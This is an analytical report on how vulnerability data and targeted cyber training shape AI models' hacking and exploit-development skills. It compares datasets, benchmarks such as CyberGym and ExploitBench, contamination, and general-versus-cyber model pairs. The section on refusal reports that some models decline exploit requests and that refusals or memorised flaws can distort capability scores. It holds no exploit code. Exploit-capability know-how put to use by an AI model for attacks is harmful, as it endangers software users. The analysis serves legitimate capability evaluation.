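The record can also supply labelled examples for fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A typical example is a function (a block of code that does one job) labelled as vulnerable or safe. Researchers often label the version before a patch as vulnerable and the version after it as safe. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 88% of studies on machine learning for vulnerability detection worked with single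 functions in this way. The labels have to be right, because the model learns to reproduce them, including any errors. They also give the model an answer without the reasoning behind it.

The most demanding way to use a vulnerability database is as a source of reproducible flaws. Each consists of a past flaw in a program that still runs and an automatic check of whether an attempt has triggered it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on such checks. Because the model learns from its own attempts, training can improve how it searches for flaws, a process that written records mostly leave out. The check also catches many mistakes that would survive in a labelled dataset, because it depends on what the program does rather than on someone's description of it. Reproducible flaws are therefore the most valuable of the three uses, at least for models that can already solve some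 of them. A model that fails every attempt at a flaw gets no reward and learns little from it, so how much a developer can gain from this data depends partly on the model's general ability.

Reproducible flaws also take the most work to collect. CyberGym, though built as a test, gives an idea of how much. OSS-Fuzz already stores an input that triggers each flaw, but Wang and colleagues still had to confirm that every flaw could be reproduced, discard those with uninformative descriptions and remove near-duplicates. They took 1,368 of their 1,507 flaws from an earlier collection and added 139 newer ones. The total is about half a percent of the number of records on the CVE list.

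The median project containing these flaws has 387,491 lines of code, and the median patch changes seven of them. When Wang and colleagues compared scaffolds, they limited spending on model runs to about $2 per flaw on average. At that price, one attempt at every flaw costs about $3,000, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each.

Tests that require a full exploit, such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench, are smaller still. Automatic checks also work much better for some flaws than for others. CyberGym, for example, is limited to flaws that sanitizers can detect. Sanitizers watch a running program for errors such as out-of-bounds memory reads. A password left in the code can be just as dangerous, but it does not make the program crash, so a sanitizer would not detect it.

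### Defects in the labelled data

The problems with labelled examples are the best documented. Li and colleagues examined seven public collections, which together held 304,726 pairs of supposedly vulnerable and fixed functions. Earlier studies had found that between 20% and 71% of the labels in such collections were wrong. One common cause is that programmers often tidy up other code in the same patch that fixes a vulnerability, so labelling every function the patch changed as vulnerable mislabels some that were safe.

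The labels for weakness type were often wrong too. They matched the NVD for only 43% of examples in the DiverseVul collection, 71% in BigVul and 75% in PrimeVul. Li and colleagues corrected 12,127 such labels across the collections.

Removing duplicates cut the 304,726 pairs to 100,745, but this drop overstates the duplication, because most of the discarded pairs came from BigVul and had identical code before and after the fix. BigVul includes many functions that a fix left unchanged, as examples of safe code, so they are useless as pairs but not necessarily mistakes. True repetition was worst in CVEfixes, where 54% of the pairs were copies of others. Collections also overlap, with almost 70% of PrimeVul appearing in DiverseVul. A model trained on DiverseVul and tested on PrimeVul would therefore be tested mostly on examples it had already seen.

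The collections favour certain languages and types of flaws. Four of the seven consist mainly of C and C++ code. Memory errors dominate BigVul and PrimeVul, while CleanVul and SafeCoder contain mostly web application flaws. Li and colleagues merged all seven and counted examples of the 25 weakness types that MITRE considers most dangerous. The most common type had 166 times as many examples as the rarest, which was passwords and other credentials left in code.

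To find out what models learn from such data, Li and colleagues built BenchVul, an independent test with 50 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions for each of the 25 types. Seven researchers checked a sample of 275 pairs and judged 92% of them correct. After training on BigVul, UniXcoder, a small model for code, reached an accuracy of 0.776 on held-out examples from the same collection. On BenchVul its accuracy fell to 0.519, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, since half of the functions are vulnerable. It had apparently learned features of BigVul that had little to do with vulnerabilities.

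A difference in programming languages could explain some of the fall, so the table below uses only the C and C++ part of BenchVul. It shows UniXcoder's accuracy after training on six of the collections, ordered from least to most reliable. A fix counts as valid if the collection identifies all of its changes and no others.

| Training data | Valid fixes, according to earlier studies | Accuracy on the collection's own test | Accuracy on BenchVul (C and C++) |
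|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25.0% | 0.776 | 0.552 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36.0% | 0.595 | 0.517 |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 0.713 | 0.621 |
| DiverseVul | 60.0% | 0.588 | 0.697 |
| PrimeVul | 86.0% | 0.549 | 0.706 |
| CleanVul | 90.6% | 0.665 | 0.674 |

Accuracy on unfamiliar code tends to rise with the share of valid fixes in the training collection (rank correlation 0.77, across only six collections). Training on CleanVul gives slightly lower accuracy than its reliability would suggest, perhaps because it contains mostly web flaws. Accuracy on a collection's own test is a poor guide to the collection's quality, since the least reliable collection produced the highest score.

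Quality also mattered more than quantity. UniXcoder reached an accuracy of 0.647 on the whole of BenchVul when trained on all the public collections, combined and deduplicated. Li and colleagues then used language models to filter the same material down to the 38,863 pairs of TitanVul, and accuracy rose to 0.767. Adding artificial examples of rare flaws raised it to 0.874. These gains may not carry over fully to other code, because TitanVul and BenchVul draw on the same seven collections, and the method that produced the artificial examples also produced part of BenchVul. UniXcoder scored much lower on TitanVul's own test, at 0.584, which suggests that BenchVul is easier.

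The study is weak evidence about the strongest models. The largest model it tested has about three billion parameters, and all the models judged single functions without running any code. A current model can read the surrounding code and run tests to check for a suspected vulnerability. But the study does show that the amount of vulnerability data is a poor measure of what a model can learn from it, so a developer with a smaller, cleaner collection may have an advantage over one with more records.

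Reproducible flaws avoid many of the labelling errors but have other biases. In CyberGym, three types of crashes account for 60% of the flaws, and ten of the 188 projects account for 38%. A model could improve a lot on such a set by getting better at a few kinds of memory errors in familiar types of software.

### Separating recall from skill

Models may have trained on descriptions of the vulnerabilities used in tests such as CyberGym, so their scores can reflect recall as well as skill, a problem evaluators call contamination. Recall could help a lot, since Wang and colleagues found that success rates rose greatly when they gave models a crash trace or the patch itself. A model that has memorized the patch has the same advantage without the testers knowing.

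The usual way to detect contamination is to compare a model's success rates on flaws from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Wang and colleagues did this for two models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the flaws from before its cutoff and 12.1% of those from after it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of an effect from contamination.

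A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose a model recalls a fraction r of the older flaws and solves all the others at the rate s at which it solves new ones. Then

score before cutoff = r + (1 − r) · s

score after cutoff = s

and therefore

r = (before − after) / (1 − after)

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, r is about zero. For GPT-4.1 it is 4.3%, which would mean that recalled flaws make up nearly half of the model's successes on older flaws. The evidence for this is thin because CyberGym has few recent flaws. If the later group contained about 140, GPT-4.1's 5.6% success rate means eight successes, while its 9.7% rate on older flaws would have meant about fourteen. The difference could be due to chance, or to the later flaws being harder, if fuzzing tends to find the easier flaws in a project first.

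Comparing dates has other weaknesses. A CVE record's publication date is the date of disclosure, as Poleg points out, and people may have found the flaw much earlier. For open-source software, the patch may already have been public, and a model could have read it before its cutoff. The method also stops working as a test ages. CyberGym's newest flaws date from April 2025, so there are no later flaws to compare for a model whose training data run past that month, and the 2025 result does not show how much newer models recall.

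Evaluators can replace old flaws in their tests with new ones, and the surge of CVE records in 2026 gives them plenty to choose from. But NIST now enriches a smaller share of new records, and turning a record into a reproducible flaw takes a lot of work. The next generation of models may also have been trained on descriptions of the flaws that evaluators chose.

Another option is to remove everything in the test from the training data, as Li and colleagues did with BenchVul, but only whoever trains the model can do that.

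Zero-days most clearly separate skill from memorization of public data, so Carlini and colleagues put more weight on them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, some of the inputs that models produced for old flaws also crashed the latest versions of the programs. Manual analysis traced these crashes to 15 zero-days and two flaws that were public but still unpatched. Such finds show some skill, but they are harder to score because nobody knows how many flaws the models missed.

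Contamination also affects the comparison between scale and data. Larger models generally memorise more of their training text, so if a large model beats a small one on flaws disclosed before both models' training cutoffs, part of its lead may come from memorisation. The comparison would then overstate how much size adds to skill.

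## The argument that targeted training makes the difference

Beren Millidge offered a rival explanation in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He thinks Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks, and that this training produced most of the gain in its hacking skills. He calls the argument highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

Millidge thinks scale matters too. He guesses that Mythos Preview has 10 to 20 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which would make it the first of a new generation of larger models. He thinks pretraining at that size makes a model slightly better at almost everything, while reinforcement learning on chosen tasks produces large gains in a few areas.

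The argument has four premises. A successful attack is easier to check than to achieve, there is plenty of software to practice on, coding agents already had enough skill to start learning, and sharp gains in one domain usually follow training aimed at that domain. Millidge concludes that Anthropic probably trained Mythos Preview on cyber tasks.

### Why security suits automatic rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a check that is quick to run and hard to fool. A model may need hours to find an input that triggers a flaw, but checking a candidate only requires running the program. CyberGym's rule for success could serve as a reward, and its requirement that the input not crash the patched program excludes crashes with unrelated causes. For memory errors, such checks are very reliable. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found,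 and all were real. Most other skills that developers want to teach models, such as giving good legal advice, lack such a check.

Millidge's first premise holds best for memory errors and capture-the-flag exercises, because sanitizers miss many other kinds of flaws. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, which fits Millidge's account. But they looked for memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, so the pattern may reflect how they tested the model rather than how Anthropic trained it.

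Anyone can download open-source programs for a model to practice on. Ready-made tasks are scarcer because reproducing a past flaw takes work, but a model that searches for new crashes needs only a program and a sanitizer. Millidge adds that Anthropic had a head start because it already tested its models' cyber skills for safety reasons and could have turned those tests into training tasks. Its crash test on roughly 7,000 entry points would have been a natural candidate, though there is no evidence that Anthropic used it this way.

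The premise about starting skill matters because a model learns from its successes and so has to succeed occasionally. If it succeeds on a task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a success rate of 0.01% has a 0.16% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so it would almost never get a reward. Opus 4.6 exploited Firefox twice in several hundred attempts. If it made about 300, its success rate was 0.7%, which gives a 10% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. A success rate that looks negligible in a test can therefore be high enough to start training.

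Millidge thinks coding agents had reached this point by early 2026, and that Anthropic could reuse the isolated computers and other tools it had built to train them. So even on his account, the cyber training depended on general training.

### From a sharp gain to a training target

The argument depends mainly on the premise that sharp gains usually follow targeted training, because the other premises show only that Anthropic could have trained Mythos Preview this way. Millidge's examples are competition mathematics, competition programming and software engineering by coding agents, where scores rose quickly after developers trained models on each. He sees a similar profile in Mythos Preview, with huge gains in security, substantial gains in software engineering and smaller gains in most other areas. On some tests, existing models still beat it.

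He thinks this is because large models have a lot of unused capacity, which training on well-chosen tasks brings out. He says that even small models can reach performance that once required more than a trillion parameters, and that the main obstacle is building the tasks.

The profile is less clear than it first appears. Epoch AI agrees that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. But Anthropic's own index points to a broad acceleration, and steady gains in reliability could also sharply increase the number of completed exploits.

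The rule is also hard to test, because undisclosed training can explain any jump and only the developer can show that it did not happen. Millidge noticed another jump in Mythos Preview's scores, on a test of following links through very long texts, and suspects that Anthropic trained on similar puzzles. He may be right about both jumps.

Millidge also suggests that Mythos Preview was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyber tasks. However, Anthropic had already worked on Sonnet 4.5's security skills, though it did not say what kind of training it used. That earlier work makes it more plausible that Mythos Preview had some security training, but it weakens the explanation for the timing of the jump. If earlier models also had such training, Anthropic must have used more of it or a different kind to get a different result.

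Anthropic's *Research Engineer*, an undated job advert, shows that the company has a team for reinforcement learning in cybersecurity. The team builds training tasks, and its work goes into "production training runs". The advert describes the team's goals as defensive, including secure coding and fixing vulnerabilities, and does not name the models the team has worked on.

Anthropic, however, says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities. If Millidge means that Anthropic rewarded the model for writing exploits, the two accounts conflict. They are compatible if Anthropic trained the model only to find and fix flaws and it became skilled at exploiting them as a result, or if Anthropic gave it no more security tasks than it gave earlier models.

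Anthropic's descriptions of later models suggest that it trains some models on security. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, and Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities". Anthropic would have little reason to point this out if none of its models had such training. Mythos Preview's training probably included some security tasks, but it is much less certain that they caused most of the model's gain.

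Outsiders can test Millidge's account. If the main obstacle is building the tasks, existing open-weight models should reach similar cyber capability once someone trains them similarly. He expected this to happen within a year. Several research groups have since trained open-weight models on security data, but none has shown a model that matches Mythos Preview at exploitation.

### What security training does for open-weight models

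The improvement is easiest to see on tests of knowledge. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters and added mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and final fine-tuning. They trained on security texts that another model had rewritten, including vulnerability records, catalogues of attack techniques and defensive guidance. Across 13 tests, the smaller model's average rose from 48.6% to 61.7% and the larger one's from 54.6% to 63.2%. The smaller model also beat the 58.1% average of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters that had not had this mid-training.

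These averages are weak evidence of hacking ability because most of the tests use multiple-choice questions or cover threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods. More than a quarter of the 8-billion-parameter model's average gain comes from one threat-intelligence task, on which its score rose from 9.4% to 57.3%. Its scores on general tests also rose, from 82.5% to 85.8%, so some of the improvement may come from the ordinary instructions that Ovadia and colleagues mixed into the training.

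The researchers took more care than most to keep test material out of the training data. They removed records that appear in the tests and any training example that shared 13 consecutive words with the tests. They acknowledge that this cannot catch paraphrases. This gap matters because much of the training data consists of reworded public records, and several of the tests draw on the same records.

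The study also supports the finding that the quality of vulnerability data matters more than the amount. Ovadia and colleagues trained another copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on about twice as much raw security text. That copy also improved, but it did worse on nearly all the tests than the one trained on rewritten text.

Training helped much less when the models had to judge whether code was vulnerable. PrimeVul pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version, and a model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 2% to 10% when it answered directly and from 13% to 15% when it reasoned first. Both trained scores were below the 25% expected from labeling each function at random.

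Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, report much better results from specialised models, but they tested their own company's products. They trained an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters on generated examples of attack and defence. The version for defenders labelled 87.3% of 150 functions correctly, compared with 83.3% for Codex 5.3, the best of six leading models. The difference of six functions could easily be due to chance. The specialised model wrongly flagged 9.7% of safe functions, compared with 15% to 46% for the leading models.

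Dahiya and colleagues give no score for the 80-billion-parameter model before its security training, so their results cannot show what that training added. They are also not a clean comparison of specialised and general models, because Codex 5.3 is presumably GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI says it trained directly to find vulnerabilities.

The study's largest gains came from scaffolds. Dahiya and colleagues planted 118 flaws in five web applications and ran Claude with four setups, three of which are shown here.

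| Setup with Claude | Flaws found, of 118 |
|---|---|
| A plain instruction | 17 |
| Added security tools | 36 |
| Added tools and a professional testing method | 83 |

They conclude that method matters more than scale and call for models built specifically for security. But their method was in the software around a general model, so the experiment is evidence for scaffolds, not for specialised training. The choice of model still mattered, since Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 flaws with the same method. The company also used the five applications as training environments for its own models, so the applications are a poor test of those models.

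The strongest result for targeted training comes from CyberGym. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on GLM 5.2's successful attempts at security tasks. With one hour per task, Qwen's success rate rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. Two larger general models did worse with the same tools and time limit. Kimi K2.7, with a trillion parameters, scored 51.7%, and GLM 5.2, with 744 billion, scored 43.3%.

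The trained model also worked more methodically. It built programs with a memory-error detector 1,795 times, up from 155, and submitted five or more guesses on only 2% of tasks, down from 10.4%. This fits Millidge's idea of unused capacity, because the model may have needed better working habits more than new knowledge. Results from Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, also fit. It solved 28.9% of CyberGym's tasks in one attempt under a cost limit, and 66.7% when Anthropic allowed 30 attempts and removed the limit, with no further training. A model that can solve a task only some of the time has a lot to gain from training that makes it more reliable.

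However, memorisation could account for some of the gain in *CyberFactory*. CyberGym's flaws come from OSS-Fuzz and from ARVO, a collection of reproducible flaws built on it, and Yang and colleagues drew training tasks from both. They do not describe removing CyberGym's flaws from the training data. The formula for recall gives a sense of how much overlap it would take to explain the entire gain:

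r = (0.581 − 0.296) / (1 − 0.296) ≈ 0.40

The model would have to recall solutions to about 40% of the flaws, which is a lot but possible. GLM 5.2 solved 46.5% of the tasks per attempt when it had written guidance on how to analyse vulnerabilities, so its successful attempts could have covered that many. Testing the model on flaws found after its training would show how much of the gain is skill.

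Training on exploits themselves has produced mixed results. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, a Cisco study, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on public exploits, rewritten by Kimi-K2.5, for about 4,500 flaws. They asked the trained model to draft exploits for 68 other flaws, and GPT-5.2 scored each draft out of 26.

| Type of flaw | Number of flaws | Before training | After training |
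|---|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution (running commands on someone else's computer) | 46 | 6.58 | 9.38 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 22 | 13.53 | 10.18 |

The 42.5% improvement that Chen and colleagues highlight is for remote code execution alone. The average across remote code execution and path traversal, weighted by the number of flaws of each type, rises by only about 0.8 points, or 9%. Chen and colleagues suggest that path traversal relies more on memorised patterns and remote code execution on longer reasoning, but they did not test this.

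Even the gain on remote code execution only partly reflects better hacking skill, since nearly a third of it came from the score for avoiding harmful side effects. The score for targeting the right flaw in the right way rose from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. Nobody ran the drafts, so the scores do not show how many would have worked. The scale also ranks some models oddly. GPT-5 scored 4.10 on remote code execution, below the untrained Qwen3-8B, probably more because GPT-5 tends to avoid writing exploits than because it is less able.

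How well targeted training makes up for size seems to depend on the task.

| Test | Before training | After training | Larger general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 security tests (Ovadia and colleagues) | 48.6% | 61.7% | 58.1% (Qwen3-235B) |
| CyberGym (Yang and colleagues) | 29.6% | 58.1% | 51.7% (Kimi K2.7) |
| Remote code execution drafts, out of 26 (Chen and colleagues) | 6.58 | 9.38 | 12.21 (Qwen3-235B) |

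The trained models outperformed larger ones on knowledge and on triggering known flaws. But the trained 8-billion-parameter model still did worse at drafting exploits than even an untrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 10.44. Exploit development is also where Mythos Preview improved most.

### From these models to the frontier

A weak model has more room to improve than a strong one. In Ovadia and colleagues' study, security training added 13.1 points to the 8-billion-parameter model but only 8.6 to the 32-billion-parameter one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model had already been through general fine-tuning before its security training. Still, the most advanced models already know much of what these datasets teach, so the same data would probably add less to them. Millidge could reply that larger models also have more unused capacity. None of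 these studies used a model large enough to settle the question.

The data also came from other models, often stronger ones, so distillation may explain some of the gains. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the teacher, or the model that supplied the data, was Kimi-K2.5. It scored 14.54 on remote code execution, and training Qwen3-8B on its rewritten exploits closed about a third of the gap between the two models' scores. In the experiment, this gain counts as an effect of targeted data, but the data was good partly because the teacher was large and capable, and it would not exist if nobody had trained large general models.

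This matters for the dispute because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. A student model can acquire skills that its teacher gained through scale. Its success shows how easily a capability can spread once one model has it, but doesn't explain how the first model got it.

The objection applies to some studies more than others. Ovadia and colleagues used a teacher with 30 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active at a time, mainly to reword documents they supplied. The 32-billion-parameter model still gained 8.6 points, a gain that can hardly have come from a stronger model.

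In *CyberFactory*, the student model scored 58.1%, while its teacher, GLM 5.2, scored 46.5% even with written guidance. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues trained the student only on the teacher's attempts that passed an automatic check. A frontier developer could filter its own model's attempts in the same way, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does something similar. The student's result is the best experimental support for Millidge's argument, provided the gain does not come mostly from memorised flaws.

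None of the four studies, though, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to attack software, which is the kind of training Millidge has in mind. Ovadia and colleagues came closest, applying it to three tasks such as naming the type of weakness in a piece of code. Their mid-trained model started ahead of the ordinary Qwen3-8B and stayed ahead throughout. This supports the premise about starting skill, but the tasks only required the model to give the right label. Chen and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for future work.

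The four studies also did not measure whether security training makes a model better at producing working exploits, which is the ability that needs explaining. They do show that targeted data can greatly improve a fairly small model's performance on a narrow task, so Millidge's explanation is possible. Whether it is correct depends on how much such training adds to a model already as capable as Mythos Preview, and an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model cannot measure that.

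## Models from the same developer with more and less cyber training

Outsiders cannot retrain a frontier model without its cyber training, but they can compare two large models from the same developer that had different amounts of cyber training. OpenAI offers two of its leading models in both a general version and one with extra cyber training. Anthropic and Reflection, a newer developer of open-weight models, say they left cyber material out of the training for some models they have released.

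These comparisons are the best public evidence on what targeted training adds to a strong model, because two models from one developer usually share much of their general data and training methods, and the developer normally tests them with the same scaffold. If one model was trained from the other, they also share their pretraining, so scale cannot explain a difference between them. A comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, for example, has none of these advantages.

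Such a pair measures

A(S, T₁, C, F) − A(S, T₀, C, F)

where T₀ is the cyber training that the general version received and T₁ is the larger amount that the cyber version received. The difference equals the full contribution of targeted training only if T₀ is zero. Otherwise it is the value of an extra dose, which could be small even if the first dose had a large effect.

### OpenAI's general and cyber models

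OpenAI has made cyber versions of two successive general models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a two-by-two table of the four models, each row shows what extra cyber training adds, and each column shows what a newer general model adds. The results come from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (June 2026) and *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026).

| | General version | With extra cyber training |
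|---|---|---|
| Older model | GPT-5.5: 81.8% on CyberGym, 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro, 25.95% on ExploitGym | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% on CyberGym, 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, 39.5% on ExploitGym |
| Newer model | GPT-5.6 Sol: better on ExploitBench at 300 turns and on finding and reporting flaws | GPT-5.6-Cyber: better on ExploitGym and on finding new flaws and rating their severity |

In its post, OpenAI reports which of the newer models did better on each test but gives no scores, so the table cannot show whether using a newer general model improves results more than extra cyber training does.

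The GPT-5.5 pair does have scores, and the cyber version led on all three tests, by 3.8 points on CyberGym, 6.7 on SEC-bench Pro and 13.6 on ExploitGym. SEC-bench Pro requires long searches for flaws in complex software and a proof of concept for each flaw.

Points are a poor way to compare these gains, because a model that already scores 82% has little room to improve. The curve behind Epoch AI's index suggests a better measure. Rearranged, it becomes

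log(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − D)

where p is the score. A given rise in capability C therefore multiplies the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by the same factor on every test with the same steepness a. The extra training multiplied the odds by about 1.3 on CyberGym, 1.4 on SEC-bench Pro and 1.9 on ExploitGym. It still helped most with exploit development.

The results for the newer pair are mixed. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further to find zero-days, chain exploits and refuse less. It beat Sol on ExploitGym. It also did better on an internal test in which a model searches the current release of an open-source project, writes the most damaging proof of concept it can and reports how serious the flaw is. OpenAI credits the specialised training for this lead.

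GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on another internal test. In this test, a model searches a project with at least one known flaw and earns points for serious findings, a working proof of concept and a good report. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well the model finds flaws, but OpenAI has not published separate scores for the findings and the reports.

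Sol's lead on ExploitBench is harder to dismiss because the benchmark checks exploits automatically and gives no credit for writing. Sol did better at the standard limit of 300 turns and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed at 600 turns, but OpenAI does not report that it closed. The extra training therefore improved results on one exploit test but not on ExploitBench, which OpenAI considers the harder of the two. This suggests that what the model learned was fairly narrow.

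The two models also differ in inference compute. OpenAI ran each at its highest public reasoning setting, where GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens than Sol. Some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead on ExploitGym may therefore come from longer reasoning, which could also explain why it did relatively better on ExploitBench with more turns.

GPT-5.6-Cyber has also found serious flaws in real software, including two in V8 that an attacker could combine and more than 400 in the kernel of a popular operating system. These finds show that the model is capable, but OpenAI does not report testing Sol on the same software, so they don't show what the extra training added.

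On the finding-and-reporting test, Sol beat GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older model with extra cyber training. One generation of progress therefore improved performance more than the extra training OpenAI had given the older model. Some of that progress may itself have come from cyber training, because Sol may have had more of it than GPT-5.5.

### Refusal and inability

Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber differ most in how often they refuse. OpenAI asked its models to do advanced security work, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing a login, and counted how often they complied.

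| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, access for approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The sixtyfold difference reflects willingness to comply rather than skill, and OpenAI does not report checking whether the answers would work. Sol completed almost none of these requests, yet it beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench. It can evidently write exploits but declines requests that look like ones it should refuse, and benchmark tasks in a sealed environment apparently do not look like such requests.

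Nearly all of Sol's refusals on this test must come from the model's own training. Approved defenders use Sol without the outer filters that screen requests, and removing these filters raised its completion rate by only half a percentage point.

Refusals can distort capability tests too. If a model attempts a share w of the tasks and succeeds at a share s of those it attempts, its score is

score = w · s

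A cyber version can therefore score higher because it attempts more tasks, even if its skill has not changed. If GPT-5.5-Cyber refused nothing, GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse 34% of tasks on ExploitGym (1 − 25.95/39.5), 10% on SEC-bench Pro and 4% on CyberGym for refusals to explain the whole gap. OpenAI does not give refusal rates for these tests. It would probably have noticed a general model refusing a third of ExploitGym, so most of that gain is likely to be skill. Refusals could account for the smaller gains on the other two.

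This concern applies especially to GPT-5.5-Cyber because its first version, a preview, was meant mainly to reduce refusals. The scores above are for the June version, which OpenAI describes as both more permissive and more capable. Anyone comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5-Cyber needs to know which version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was tested.

A biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how refusals can be mistaken for inability. GPT-5.2-thinking appeared to do worse than related models, but it had declined to answer or only partly answered 30% of the questions. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts such responses as successes. This is sensible for safety, since someone may find a way around the refusals, but it would be misleading in a comparison of training methods because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

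### Cyber training inside the general models

The "general" versions in the two-by-two table probably had some cyber training. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had directly trained to find vulnerabilities, which suggests that it trained others the same way afterward, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came later. If they had similar training, comparing them with their cyber versions measures only the effect of additional training and probably understates the total effect of targeted training.

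The effect of the first round of cyber training is better measured by comparing GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI linked GPT-5.2-Codex's stronger cyber skills to general progress in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025). Its launch figures for GPT-5.3-Codex cannot separate the effect of that model's cyber training from that of general progress. OpenAI's system card has more detailed results, including some from Irregular.

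| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag exercises, 12 attempts each | Level | Level |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's cyber range | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular: vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

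The vulnerability research score fell slightly, although training a model to identify vulnerabilities should mainly improve that skill. The clear gains were in whole operations, which depend on planning and recovering from errors. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to control a machine over an unreliable connection, which required repeated trial and error more than knowledge of flaws. These gains look more like the effect of general training for long tasks than of training to identify vulnerabilities.

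Irregular ran the two models with different scaffolds, so its comparison does not isolate the effect of training. On OpenAI's range, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, which makes the totals sensitive to luck. The older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine scenarios, one more than GPT-5.2-Codex.

The capture-the-flag results seem to conflict, since the launch figures show a ten-point gain and the system card shows none. They may come from different exercises or scoring rules. In the system card, an exercise counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, which hides any gain in reliability. If the launch figures are based on fewer attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex may have become more reliable at exercises that its predecessor already solved some of the time.

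### Opus 4.7, trained to be worse at hacking

Anthropic has instead tried to reduce the cyber skills of some models. A week after it announced Mythos Preview, it released Opus 4.7, a weaker model for general use. During training, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower cyber skills while leaving others intact.

The outcome fits that aim. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card, that its cyber skills hardly changed. If better coding normally brings better cyber skills, something must have held those skills back.

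This is suggestive, but Anthropic did not explain in the release announcement what it did or how much of the experiment went into the final model. Removing security data would reduce the model's knowledge, while training it to decline requests would only make it refuse more often. There is also no otherwise identical Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment for comparison, so the intervention may have had little effect, and the upgrade may simply not have helped with security.

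### Opus 5, trained without cyber tasks

Anthropic's statements about Opus 5, released in July 2026, are clearer, and the scores are more detailed. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8. This is broader than SecurityWeek's account, which mentioned only offensive tasks. The system card's wording is slightly weaker: "We did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks." Both statements, like Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview, allow for security material in the general training data.

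Opus 5 can be compared with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger model for security work. Opus 4.8 was also trained without cyber tasks, so the gap between the two Opus models shows what general progress can do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which is for general release, as configurations of one model, so Fable 5's coding scores can stand in for those of Mythos 5.

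The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was closed by Opus 5:

share closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Ability | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Coding | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80.0% (Fable 5) | 93% |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 59.0% | 68.8% | 69.7% (Fable 5) | 92% |
| OSS-Fuzz targets, at least a crash | Discovery | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
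| OSS-Fuzz targets, full control | Exploitation | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | Exploitation | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in all runs | Exploitation | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench | Multi-stage attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

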